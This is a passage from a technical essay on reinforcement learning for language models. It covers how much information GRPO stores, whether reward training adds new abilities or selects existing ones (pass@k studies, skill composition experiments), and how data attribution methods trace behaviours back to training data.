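Facts that a model cannot guess are a harder test. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) planted secrets in the training questions of a model with half a billion weights. One question asked for the code of user80400, and the answer was 49. They then trained the same small set of added weights, called a LoRA adapter, either to predict the answers or with GRPO.

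Training the model to predict the answers stored 92% of the information in the two-digit secrets and 60% of the information in the eight-digit ones. Training with GRPO stored none of either. During GRPO training, the model never guessed an eight-digit secret correctly. It made 1,536 guesses at each of the two-digit secrets that appeared most often, and between 0 and 10 of those guesses were correct. These few successes made the model slightly more likely to produce the correct codes, but still less likely than if it chose at random among all two-digit codes.

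GRPO can store an answer that the model already gives often. In the same study, GRPO trained the model on 2,000 three-digit additions, most of which the model could already do. It stored about 57 bits specific to those examples, while training on the answers stored about 193 bits. GRPO used 48,000 attempts, so it stored far less than one bit per attempt.

Developers can give a model more than one bit of feedback per rollout. A verifier can award partial credit, although the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative doubts that a model could use more than a few bits of a finely graded score. AlphaGo Zero's search targets and DeepSeek-V4's on-policy distillation give much more detailed feedback than a pass or fail. The search targets came only from the rules of Go and computation, whereas a teacher model's probabilities can also pass on facts the teacher learned from documents.

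Tool outputs are a bigger exception, because they bring in information from outside both the model and the verifier. Suppose a coding agent queries a company's database, and an error message reveals that a column is called `cust_ref`. The agent uses the name, and its program passes. The reward is one bit, but the update strengthens a response that contains the whole name. The model may retain the name, or it may only get better at reading error messages. To reproduce this training run, the developer in the earlier example would also need a record of the tool outputs.

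Thinking Machines Lab also points out that the limit may apply only to policy gradients. An agent that trains itself to predict what it will observe, as well as to succeed, could learn much more from each episode.

### Contingent information and universal structure

Cowsik and colleagues distinguish contingent information from universal structure to explain why networks that had trained only on self-generated programs got better at predicting text, images and sound. Contingent information is specific to the world or source that produced the data, such as the name of a river. Universal structure, such as copying, repetition or nesting, appears in data from many sources. Counting bits does not capture this kind of difference, for example between a customer's reference number and a way of solving equations.

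A standard formula predicts a model's error *L* from its number of weights *N* and the amount of training data. Cowsik and colleagues split the data term in two:

$$L=E+B\,D_c^{-\beta}+C\,D_u^{-\gamma}+A\,N^{-\alpha}$$

*D_c* measures how much contingent information the model can draw on, and *D_u* does the same for universal structure. *E* is the error that no model could remove, and the other letters are constants. During self-play, *D_c* stays fixed while *D_u* grows. If *D_u* grows as a power of the training time *T*, with exponent η, the formula becomes

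$$L=E'+C'\,T^{-\gamma\eta}+A\,N^{-\alpha}$$

The missing contingent information is now part of a higher floor on the model's error, *E′*. Suppose it accounts for 1.5 bits of error per byte and missing universal structure accounts for another 2, and that each tenfold increase in self-play removes a quarter of the error from missing structure. That error falls from 2 bits to 1.5 after the first increase and to about 1.1 after the second. The 1.5 bits from missing contingent information remain however long the training continues.

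Ordinary text supplies both kinds of information, and the term that falls more slowly determines how fast the total error falls. Error fell about as fast in self-play as in direct training on natural data, so Cowsik and colleagues cautiously suggest that universal structure may account for an important part of what models gain from more natural data.

They offer the formula as a simple interpretation of their results, and they did not measure either kind of information separately. The comparison of speeds is also weak evidence. The two speeds could match by coincidence, since self-play depends on how fast the generator produces structure and ordinary training depends on how fast text supplies it. The higher floor has firmer support, because a network cannot compute the name of a river from unrelated programs.

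### What computation can find

A proof technique such as induction is universal structure because its validity follows from the axioms. A model that searches for proofs and has its steps checked in Lean could therefore find induction without reading about it. It would not learn the name "induction", which is a convention. Deleting every textbook chapter on induction from the training data would reliably keep the model from learning the name, but not necessarily from learning the technique.

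In chess, too, self-play can discover a plan to attack the king that works against the best defence, because the rules determine whether it works. The rules don't determine whether a particular grandmaster tends to defend badly against that plan, so learning this requires records of the grandmaster's games or games against them.

A random password is contingent, even though a program can check it perfectly. The checker rejects wrong guesses without indicating which ones are close, so there is no structure to learn. A 16-character password made of letters and digits has about 4.8 × 10²⁸ possibilities, and finding the right one at a billion guesses per second would take about 750 billion years on average. If a model produces such a password, it almost certainly got it from a document, a prompt or a tool output. But a model can find a short code by checking enough guesses.

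The toxicity of a chemical compound is less clear-cut. In principle, an observer with unlimited computing power could use the laws of physics to calculate the concentration that kills half the cells in a dish. Finzi and colleagues make the same point about natural data in general, but add that probably no observer that could physically exist would have enough computing power. For practical purposes, toxicity is therefore contingent. A model can estimate it from measurements of similar compounds, but someone has to test the compound to check the estimate.

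An environment can include that test. Suppose a model predicts whether each of 1,000 new compounds is toxic at a given dose, and a robotic laboratory tests them on cells and rewards correct predictions. If the model starts by guessing, it will be right about half the time, so each reward carries close to one bit, which is enough to settle a yes-or-no question. Repeated training could put all 1,000 results into the weights, even though no document contained any of them when the run began. Predicting the exact lethal concentration would be more like guessing one of Tan and colleagues' secret codes. The model would learn it much faster if the laboratory's reading appeared in the training text or if closer predictions earned larger rewards.

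A simulated laboratory could not supply the same facts. Its results would follow from the equations and measurements its programmers used to model the chemistry, so they would be only as accurate as that model.

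## Whether reward training adds abilities or selects existing ones

Morris and colleagues raised a model's mathematics scores by using reward to train only 13 parameters. This training mostly selected an ability that the model already had but seldom used. Researchers disagree about whether reward training ever adds new abilities.

Whether reward training adds abilities or only selects existing ones affects how useful a source inventory is. If it only selects, the trained model can do nothing that the base model could not. Because the base model learned from documents, those documents limit what the trained model can do, even if nobody can work out the limit from the inventory. In that case, a developer could also look for dangerous abilities before reward training by sampling the base model many times. If reward training can add abilities, neither the inventory nor the samples establish a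 limit on what the trained model can do.

### Counting successes over many attempts

A single attempt at each problem can't separate an ability the model lacks from one it rarely uses. Researchers therefore use pass@k. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

Nobody knows *p* exactly. The usual method is to draw *n* attempts, count the *c* correct ones, and work out what share of all possible groups of *k* attempts would include a correct one:

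$$\text{pass@}k=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of groups that contain only wrong answers. With 2 correct answers out of 16, pass@8 is 1 − 3,003/12,870, or 77%. Putting 2/16 into the first formula instead would give 66%, and that shortcut is too low on average. The score on a benchmark is the average over its problems.

These averages can rise even when the model loses the ability to solve some problems. Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of success on each of 100 problems. After reward training, it has an 80% chance on 60 of them and no chance on the other 40, so its average rises from 2% to 48%.

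| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 48% |
| 4 | 8% | 60% |
| 16 | 28% | 60% |
| 64 | 73% | 60% |
| 256 | 99% | 60% |

The base model overtakes the trained one at 46 attempts. The trained model is the better choice for getting an answer on the first try, but it can solve 40 fewer problems than the base model.

### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found crossing curves like these in several model families. They compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models with versions trained with GRPO on mathematics, and made similar comparisons for programming and questions about images. On the hardest benchmarks, they drew 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models solved more problems with a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens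 or hundreds of attempts.

They also followed one GRPO run on Omni-MATH, a set of competition problems:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

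After reward training, the single-attempt score on new problems nearly tripled, while the score at 256 attempts fell by 5 points. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. The trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In one batch of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the starting model had solved all but one of them.

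Lucky guesses could produce this pattern. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore removed easily guessed AIME problems and read the reasoning behind the correct answers to the hardest remaining ones. The base model had at least one sound solution for five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model for four. Six problems is a small sample, but the curves also crossed in programming, where guessing has almost no chance of passing every test.

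In a further check on only two problems, the trained model's solutions were among the base model's more likely outputs.

Training on another model's solutions gave a different result. A model trained on text written by DeepSeek-R1 scored well above its base model over the whole range of *k*. Yue and colleagues conclude that a teacher can introduce new ways of reasoning and that current reward training does not. If they are right, anyone who keeps an inventory can list the source of the new reasoning, because the teacher's solutions are documents.

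They explain this by contrasting language models with game-playing systems such as AlphaGo Zero, which learned strong play from random weights. A language model has vastly more possible outputs than a Go program has moves, so one with random weights would almost never earn a reward. Pretraining makes useful attempts likely enough to reward, but it also means that nearly every attempt resembles what the base model already does. Attempts that stray far from this are mostly nonsense and score zero.

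The runs in this study were fairly short. The one in the table stopped at 450 steps, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400. Drawing 32 rollouts per question instead of 8 raised pass@128 slightly, so limited exploration during training may explain some of the lost coverage. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much larger runs would overtake the base model.

### Remembered test problems

A base model can also solve a problem because the problem and its answer were in the pretraining data, which is called test contamination. Qwen's developers have not published their training data, so Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested for contamination indirectly. They gave models the first 60% of each problem's text and checked whether the models would write the rest word for word, and whether they would then answer correctly.

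| Model | Benchmark | Rest of problem reproduced exactly | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH-500 | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0.0% | 1.0% |

MATH-500 is an older set of competition problems, and the LiveMathBench version came out after the Qwen model. The first row is hard to explain except by memorization.

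This explains why several groups found that Qwen models improved at mathematics even when the reward was random or favoured wrong answers, while the same treatment did little for Llama or made it worse. Wu, Zhang and colleagues reproduced these results on MATH-500, then had a program generate long arithmetic expressions from random numbers, so that this second benchmark could not have leaked into the models' training data. On those expressions, only correct rewards gave steady improvement. Random rewards made training unstable, and inverted rewards quickly damaged the model's arithmetic.

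They conclude that the random rewards helped the model retrieve answers it had memorized. The Qwen base model also did badly when the prompt used a chat format it had never trained on, and much of the apparent gain only brought it back to its score without that format.

Contamination complicates both sides of the dispute. It shows that some gains that looked like learning were selection of memorised answers. But it also inflates a base model's apparent ability over many attempts, which is the measure Yue and colleagues used, and Qwen models had partly memorised several of their benchmarks. Contamination can't fully explain the crossing curves, because Llama showed them too. On the uncontaminated arithmetic problems, correct rewards took the Qwen model past what Wu, Zhang and colleagues treat as its ceiling before training, which is evidence that reward training adds abilities. Absolute Zero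 and the 13-number experiment both started from Qwen2.5 models, so their mathematics scores also call for some caution.

### Longer training

In 2025, NVIDIA developed ProRL, a recipe that trains a model for much longer to try to give it abilities the base model lacks. It uses GRPO with several additions that keep the model's answers varied, including dynamic sampling and periodic resets of the reference copy. Its developers argue that long training can teach a model to solve problems that the base model fails however many times it tries. They think base models catch up through repeated attempts mainly in subjects that pretraining covered well, such as mathematics.

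Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, tested ProRL's published models much more exhaustively. Four of the paper's co-authors also helped develop ProRL. For each problem, they checked whether the model produced a correct answer within 1,024 to 16,384 attempts, depending on the benchmark. They call the set of correct answers a model can realistically reach this way its empirical support.

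| Trained model | Solved before and after | Only after training | Only before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 |
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |

Every model lost more than it gained. ProRL's gains were mostly outside mathematics, as its developers would expect. On a few kinds of puzzle, the trained model found solutions that the starting model almost never produced. But ProRL also lost more than it gained outside mathematics, 113 against 39 for version 2.

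Chance must account for some of the entries in the last two columns. A model that finds a solution once in 8,192 attempts on average will still miss it in 37% of runs of 8,192 attempts. This makes individual cases uncertain, but chance is unlikely to have produced more losses than gains in every row.

ProRL also started from an unusual model, a small Qwen model that had already trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions and so had some of the benefits of a much larger model's reward training. The count therefore shows how little further reward training added to such a model. It is weaker evidence about what reward training adds to a model trained only on web pages and books.

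### Combining skills the model already has

Benchmarks like these test several skills at once, and nobody has separated them. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, 2025) built a task that let them control what the model knew beforehand. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. If func_15 doubles every letter and func_16 reverses the string, then func_16(func_15(cat)) is "ttaacc".

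The researchers first used rejection sampling to teach Llama 3.1 what each individual function does. They included the definitions in the prompt while the model generated its answers, then removed them before training on those answers, so the model had to memorise the definitions. In the second stage, the prompts gave only the function names. The researchers used GRPO to train one copy of the model on single functions and another on pairs, then tested both on combinations of functions that they had kept out of this second stage.

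The copy that practised single functions reached about 90% on those, but stayed under 25% on pairs and near zero on anything longer. The copy that practised pairs got 64% of new pairs right. It also improved on longer chains it had never practised, reaching around 30% on three functions, compared with 5%, and 15% on four, compared with 1%. A third copy, trained by rejection sampling on the same pairs, reached only 15% on new pairs and never passed 2.6% on three functions.

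The skill also carried over to another task. In Countdown, the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, for example 3 × 5 + 9 = 24. A model that had learned the basic Countdown operations, but had practised combining operations only on strings, scored 35% on Countdown problems with three levels.

Yuan and colleagues think studies like Yue's missed this because they averaged over problems the base model could already solve, where reward training can add little. They call this the "reranking illusion". In their task, reward training substantially raised pass@k on problems where the starting model scored near zero.

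Other groups have had mixed success in getting models to combine skills:

- In *OMEGA* (2025), reward training on separate mathematical skills produced strong results on each, but these did not reliably carry over to problems that needed both. Where a problem called for a new strategy, accuracy mostly stayed near zero.
- *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) compared the two kinds of practice on data-structure tasks, and likewise found that practising the parts was not enough.
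- *Select and Improve* (2026) chained together small algebra problems. If the model had seen worked two-part examples before reward training, it learned to handle chains of three to five parts. If it had seen none, reward training did nothing for it, even though it knew all the parts.
- Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, report that reward training preserved the depth of combination their models had learned from examples but did not increase it.

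The failure in *OMEGA* fits Yuan and colleagues' results, since their model also did not learn to combine functions by training on single ones. The results in *Select and Improve* conflict with theirs more directly, as the paper acknowledges. The difference may come from how often each model combined skills before training. GRPO provides no learning signal when every attempt in a group fails, and Yuan and colleagues' model already solved some of the pairs at the start. It had presumably also trained on a lot of code with one function nested inside another. If so, it had already learned from documents to combine functions, and reward strengthened that tendency.

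Reward training cannot reinforce a correct solution that the model never produces. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) addresses this by having a teacher help with problems at or beyond the model's limit, then using reward training to consolidate what the model learned. This raised pass@256 as well as pass@1 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. Because the first successes came from the teacher, the result supports Yue and colleagues' view that new reasoning comes from a teacher rather than from reward training.

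### An experiment with known pretraining data

Researchers can rule out that a combination was already in the pretraining data only if they know everything the data contains. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) met this requirement by pretraining a small network from scratch on an artificial language of 20 symbols.

Each rule of the language lets one symbol stand for a longer string. If c stands for "ae" and a stands for "bc", the string "bae" shrinks to "bc" and then to "a". The pretraining data consisted of sequences of single steps like these, which shrank or expanded strings without any goal. During reward training, the network had to shrink a long string to one particular symbol. It earned a reward of 1 if each step started from the result of the previous one and the last step produced the right symbol, even if some steps broke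 the rules.

The researchers limited each attempt to 256 tokens and included problems that were too long to solve one step at a time within that limit. These problems need a shortcut, such as going straight from "bae" to "a". On the two hardest levels, the pretrained network solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After GRPO, it solved problems at both levels within 16 attempts.

At first, the network's successful attempts consisted mostly of single steps. Shortcuts began to spread after about 5,000 training iterations and outnumbered single steps by about iteration 12,500, and the network increasingly reused shortcuts it had found earlier. Rejection sampling on the same problems also led to shortcuts, but many of them broke the rules. Rejection sampling trains the network to imitate every step of a successful attempt, including bad ones, whereas GRPO also makes steps that are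 common in failed attempts less likely.

The arrangement of the pretraining data mattered as much as its content. Shrinking steps had to follow one another in the data for the network to learn shortcuts reliably. When the researchers scattered these steps but kept their overall share the same, shortcuts appeared much more slowly. Both versions of the data contained nearly the same number of examples of each step.

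Abdulsalam and colleagues then gave Qwen3-4B a similar task, simplifying logic circuits. After reward training, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits at each of four difficulty levels within 16 attempts, whereas before it had rarely solved any of them in 1,024. It also correctly applied one simplification in 7 of 9 circuits, although neither the demonstrations nor the reward training had required it.

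In their view, the base model supplies ingredients and reward training builds procedures from them. The result is good evidence that reward can produce a method that appears nowhere in the training data, at least in a small and artificial setting. However, the token limit partly explains why the difference was so dramatic. With more tokens, single steps would in principle have been enough, so the network gained a faster method for a kind of problem it already had some ability to solve.

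### Better steps that look like a new ability

Reward training might also produce sudden successes without teaching the model to combine anything. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It will solve the whole problem with probability 0.5¹⁰, or 0.1%. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, the probability becomes 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. A researcher who sampled 128 attempts before training would have an 88% chance of seeing no successes, and in that case would conclude that training had created the ability.

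In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation with invented systems of algebra. In one system, an element is a row of three letters, and adding two elements moves each letter along the alphabet, so ACZ plus BBC gives BDB. Llama, Qwen and Gemma models practised only single operations, and the test problems required two to five.

Before training, a model failed some problems in all 128 attempts. After training, it solved 22.6% of them at least an eighth of the time, and its average success rate on that 22.6% was about 60%. Accuracy fell with each added operation roughly as expected from multiplying the success rates on the individual steps. The product of those rates correlated with the success rate on the whole problem, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96.

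This result can support either view. Reward only improved steps that the models could already sometimes perform, which sounds like selection. But Wang and colleagues side with those who say that reward adds abilities, because they define an ability as being able to solve a given problem within a realistic number of attempts. By that definition, the models gained some abilities, though the Llama and Gemma models also lost some, since they got worse at certain operations they had already mastered.

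Multiplying the success rates of single steps does not explain every result. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, the copy of the model that practised single functions got about 90% of them right. If it had simply applied them one after another, it should have solved about 81% of pairs and 73% of triples, but it solved under 25% of pairs and almost no triples. It lacked something else needed to combine functions, which practice on pairs supplied. Algebraic expressions may be easier to work through one operation at a time, so Wang and colleagues' models may not have had this problem.

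Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found further signs that a calculation's structure matters, not only the number and accuracy of its steps. They sorted Countdown solutions by the shape of the calculation. Models learned to solve problems with shapes they had not practised, and mastered calculations that split into two balanced halves earlier than long, lopsided ones.

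### Which of the model's choices change

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026), Zhang, Lu and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B-Base and a GRPO-trained version of it on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, after removing duplicates of the 2022 and 2023 problems from the training set. Reward training had raised the single-attempt score from 10.00% to 19.32%. They then measured how much of that 9.32-point gain they could reproduce by changing how the base model generated its answers, without training it.

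In the main test, both models read the same partial answer, and a program compared each model's top-rated next token. If the tokens differed, the program inserted the trained model's token; otherwise, the base model continued as usual.

| How the answer was generated | Single-attempt score | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.00% | – |
| Sharpened sampling at selected positions | 9.84% | None |
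| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.23% | 35% |
| The same, with its own top token wherever the models differ | 14.74% | 51% |
| Trained model's token wherever the models differ | 18.44% | 90.5% |
| Trained model alone | 19.32% | 100% |

The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens in the second-to-last row. The word "Alright" accounts for over a third of the gain. The trained model nearly always opens with "Alright, I have this problem", and forcing a base model to begin with "Alright" is enough alone to improve its results. Saying "Alright" requires no new ability, so this part of the gain looks like pure selection. The word seems to steer the model towards a way of working it already had.

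Sharpened sampling tests the simplest version of the selection theory, in which reward training only makes likely answers likelier. It raises the probability of each whole answer to the fourth power, so an answer twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. On MATH-500, this recovered between 18% and 27% of the gain from reward training for three models. On the much harder AIME problems, it gave no consistent improvement. However, the method had trouble with long answers, and the share that never reached a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, so a better sampler might recover more.

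The other borrowed tokens are harder to classify. Most were ordinary words, and only 2.6% were openings, pauses like "Wait" and similar signs of reflection. Rules that made the base model write "Wait" at set points sharply lowered its score, to 4.48% in one case. The trained model has therefore learned, among other things, where a pause is useful.

The change was also larger than the 4% figure suggests. In the successful answers that Zhang and colleagues examined most closely, the trained model changed the text about 240 times per answer, and each change affected what the base model wrote next. Answers with borrowed tokens were nearly twice as long as the base model's own.

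When Zhang and colleagues allowed 256 attempts, the base model and the trained model scored about the same (61.6% and 61.4%), as Yue and colleagues would predict. A mixture of the two reached 67.5%. This lead is statistically significant over the trained model but narrowly misses significance over the base model. The trained model's choices may therefore be more useful than its pass@k curve suggests, because reward training also made its answers less varied. Zhang and colleagues add that this does not prove that reward created lines of reasoning the base model could not produce.

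### What would count as new

No experiment could prove that a base model had no chance of solving a problem. A language model gives every token some probability, however small, so it could in theory produce any text, including every correct proof. If an ability is "new" only when the base model had no chance of showing it, then neither reward training nor any other training ever adds new abilities.

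A workable definition of a missing ability has to specify a number of attempts. If a model fails every attempt, its true success rate could still be as high as about three divided by the number of attempts, the same rule that applied to the random programs in self-play. That limit is about 2.3% after 128 failures and 0.3% after 1,024. Wang and colleagues' 128 attempts are therefore weak evidence that an ability was absent. Abdulsalam and colleagues have stronger evidence because they used 1,024 attempts and could also inspect the pretraining data and the steps.

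The number of attempts that matters depends on how many answers the user can check. Someone with a proof checker could run a base model a million times and keep the one proof that works. Someone who wants a laboratory procedure has no such checker and can't try a million procedures. For that person, a model that gets the procedure right half the time has an ability that a model with a one-in-a-million success rate lacks, and the difference is just as important if it is called "selection".

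Training also makes far more attempts than most tests do. DeepSeek-R1-Zero generated 5.3 million rollouts, and every update changed which answers were likely in the next batch. A solution that the base model would produce once in a billion attempts might become a one-in-a-thousand event after the model has improved on easier problems, and reward can then reinforce it directly. Each step selects among things the current model already does, but after thousands of steps the result can be something the original model would practically never have done.

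The evidence so far suggests that reward training does both, depending on the task. In ordinary mathematics and programming, with training runs of moderate length, it has mostly made models more reliable at things they could already do, and they have lost some rarer solutions. In controlled tasks that reward combining skills, models have learned methods that their starting versions did not have in practice, but always built them from skills learned earlier. Public experiments have mostly used models with 1 to 32 billion weights, and it's unclear how far the results apply to the largest current models, which train on many more tasks.

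Even if reward training can only combine abilities a model already has, a list of those abilities becomes much less useful for predicting what the model can do. Yuan and colleagues' 25 functions can form 625 pairs, 15,625 triples and 390,625 chains of four. A list of the 25 functions would not show whether the model could chain them.

### New results and new skills

A result that appears in no document doesn't prove that the skill behind it is new. One of the ten-step expressions in Wu, Zhang and colleagues' random arithmetic equals 6490.42220471333, a number that probably no one had ever had reason to write down. A model that gets it right has produced a new result, but it could have learned multiplication, division and the other operations it used from school textbooks.

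The Jacobian conjecture was a long-standing claim about when polynomials can undo other polynomials. In 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable showed that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The counterexample cannot have been in the training data, because nobody knew of one. But checking it takes only standard algebra, and the mathematician Terence Tao noted that it is extremely quick to verify.

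Tao also considered it highly unlikely that brute force would have found the counterexample, so something must have guided the search. That could have been a method the model developed through reward training, a method from papers about the conjecture in its training data, or a known method that reward training had made it apply much more persistently. The counterexample would look the same in all three cases, so someone would have to give the base model the same problem and a comparable number of attempts, and search the training data for the method as well as the answer, to tell them apart.

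A model can learn something without documents even when many documents describe it. AlphaZero arrived at the 12 most common human chess openings, which many books cover, without seeing a human game.

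## Tracing a learned behaviour back to its training data

A search of the training data can show that a document describes a method, but not that the model learned the method there. Researchers use data attribution to try to estimate which training examples caused a behaviour. They estimate what the model would do now if it had never trained on a given example.

The direct way to test how a training example affected a learned behaviour is to remove the example, retrain the model and compare the two models. This is too expensive to do for more than a small number of removals. Testing DeepSeek-R1-Zero's rollouts one at a time, for example, would take about 5.3 million training runs.

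### Estimating the effect of a removal

Attribution methods try to predict the result of retraining without doing it. Suppose each training example *i* has a multiplier *mᵢ* that scales its effect on training. The multiplier is 1 in the real run and would be 0 if the developer left the example out. If *f* measures the finished model, for example by its error on a test question, then for small changes

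$$f(m)\approx f(\mathbf 1)+\sum_i\beta_i\,(m_i-1),\qquad \beta_i=\frac{\partial f}{\partial m_i}\Big|_{m=\mathbf 1}$$

The slope *βᵢ* is the example's influence. If it is −0.02, leaving the example out should raise the error by about 0.02, so the example helped. Researchers add up the influences of several examples to predict the effect of removing them together.

The slope is hard to calculate because removing an early example changes every later update. Influence functions avoid following the run by treating the finished model as the point where the average training error is lowest. The influence of a document *x* is then

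$$\mathcal I_f(x)=-\nabla f(\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(x,\theta)$$

Here *L* is the model's error on the document, and *H* describes how sharply the average error curves as the model's weights θ change. Gradient similarity is cheaper because it leaves out *H*. The best-known version, TracIn, compares the two gradients at each step *t* that used the document and multiplies by the learning rate *η*:

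$$\text{TracIn}(x)=\sum_t \eta_t\,\nabla f(\theta_t)\cdot\nabla L(x,\theta_t)$$

Suppose a model has only two weights, and the gradients are (3, −1) for a document and (2, 1) for a test question. Their dot product is 3 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 5, so with a learning rate of 0.01, training on the document should lower the error on the question by about 0.05. If the question's gradient were (1, 3), the dot product would be zero and training on the document should not change the error.

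Retraining is still the only way to check these predictions. Researchers typically remove a random 1% of the examples, retrain, measure the change, and repeat with other random subsets. The rank correlation between predicted and measured changes is called the linear datamodeling score. A score of 1 means the method put the subsets in the right order, while guessing would score 0.

Two runs on the same data produce different models, because the starting weights and the order of the examples are usually random. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, note that no method can predict this variation from the data. Their method therefore fixes the starting weights and the order, then works backwards through the run to calculate each example's influence exactly. The resulting scores describe only that run. When they fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a model with 2 billion weights, on instructions, MAGIC's predictions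 had a correlation of 0.97 with the results of retraining, while earlier methods did no better than guessing.

### Facts and procedures

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used influence functions to compare how models answer factual questions with how they reason. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. Ranking a whole pretraining corpus for one question would take about as much computing as pretraining itself, so they sampled 5 million documents, containing 2.5 billion tokens. They ranked these documents by their influence on each model's answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions covered simple arithmetic, slopes of lines and linear equations.

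For 55% of the factual questions, the smaller model's 500 most influential documents included one that contained the answer. The figure was lower for the larger model, at 30%, probably because its questions were more obscure. For the reasoning questions, the researchers found the answer there only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger one. A lack of answers in the sample doesn't fully explain this, because for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the sample contained steps of the answer in documents outside the top 500.

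The influential documents for reasoning questions tended to show how to solve that kind of problem. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's 100 most influential documents included code or mathematics for calculating a slope, such as a JavaScript function that finds the equation of a line through two points. Documents that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others, even though the numbers were different. Factual questions mostly had no such overlap.

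A model's knowledge of a fact therefore often comes from particular documents, while its reasoning draws on many documents that demonstrate a procedure, each of which usually has less effect. Deleting a few pages might remove the model's knowledge of a fact, but deleting the JavaScript function would probably not stop it from calculating slopes.

Influence can come from many documents without being evenly spread among them. For the larger model, the top-ranked documents held a greater share of the total influence for reasoning than for facts, though Ruis and colleagues say this may be noise. The sample could also have missed rare documents that matter a great deal for reasoning, but the researchers consider this unlikely because the documents they did find were so relevant.

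Ruis and colleagues tested their method on a smaller fine-tuning dataset. Removing influential examples and retraining reduced accuracy more than removing random ones did. They could not run the same test on pretraining data. Cohere had fine-tuned the models that wrote the answers on sample answers, without reinforcement learning, so the study provides a baseline for what pretraining contributes. It does not show what happens to the pattern it found after reinforcement learning.

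### Following a skill through training

Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, tested attribution on a skill whose origins they controlled. They trained models with 86 million and 152 million weights from scratch to predict text, without reinforcement learning. Half the corpus was web text, and the rest was program-generated arithmetic in four formats, which they call data families. The training data had problems that multiply and then add, but the 200 test problems reverse that order. The larger model eventually solved all 200, while models trained only on web text solved none.

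MAGIC could not trace this skill through the whole run. As it works backwards, it tracks a set of numbers that grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. Over the 30,518 steps of one run of the smaller model, even the lower rate multiplies a number by about 10⁵³, and 44.7% of the influence scores overflowed. Limiting the growth produced usable scores, but they barely predicted the results of retraining, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.22 in two runs. Each check used only 12 retrained models, so neither result is distinguishable from chance, though a modest real correlation is possible.

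Over short stretches, the same method worked very well. Lee and colleagues took the 152-million-weight model at four points in its training, continued each for 100 steps on new data, and attributed only those steps:

| Test problems solved at the start | Correlation with retraining |
|---|---|
| 0 of 200 | 0.99 |
| 17 of 200 | 0.86 |
| 89 of 200 | 0.99 |
| 174 of 200 | 0.99 |

The measurement was the model's error in predicting the text of the answers, and this error falls gradually. The number of problems solved changed little within each window. The high correlations therefore show that MAGIC can trace small improvements along the way, but not that it can identify which examples produced the jump from 0 to 200 problems solved.

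Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, explain why longer training runs are harder to trace. Trajectory-based methods approximate each update with a straight line. The errors add up over the steps, and a higher learning rate makes each one larger. Many methods also assume simple gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with AdamW, a more complicated algorithm. When Deng and colleagues accounted for AdamW while fine-tuning a model with about 1 billion weights, the correlation between predictions and the results of retraining rose from 0.33 to 0.67 at their lowest learning rate, but only from 0.16 to 0.28 at their highest.

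A ranking can also look plausible and be wrong. In *MathaMAGICal*, simple gradient similarity at a single checkpoint rated arithmetic as helpful and web text as harmful, as expected, but its correlation with the results of retraining was close to zero.

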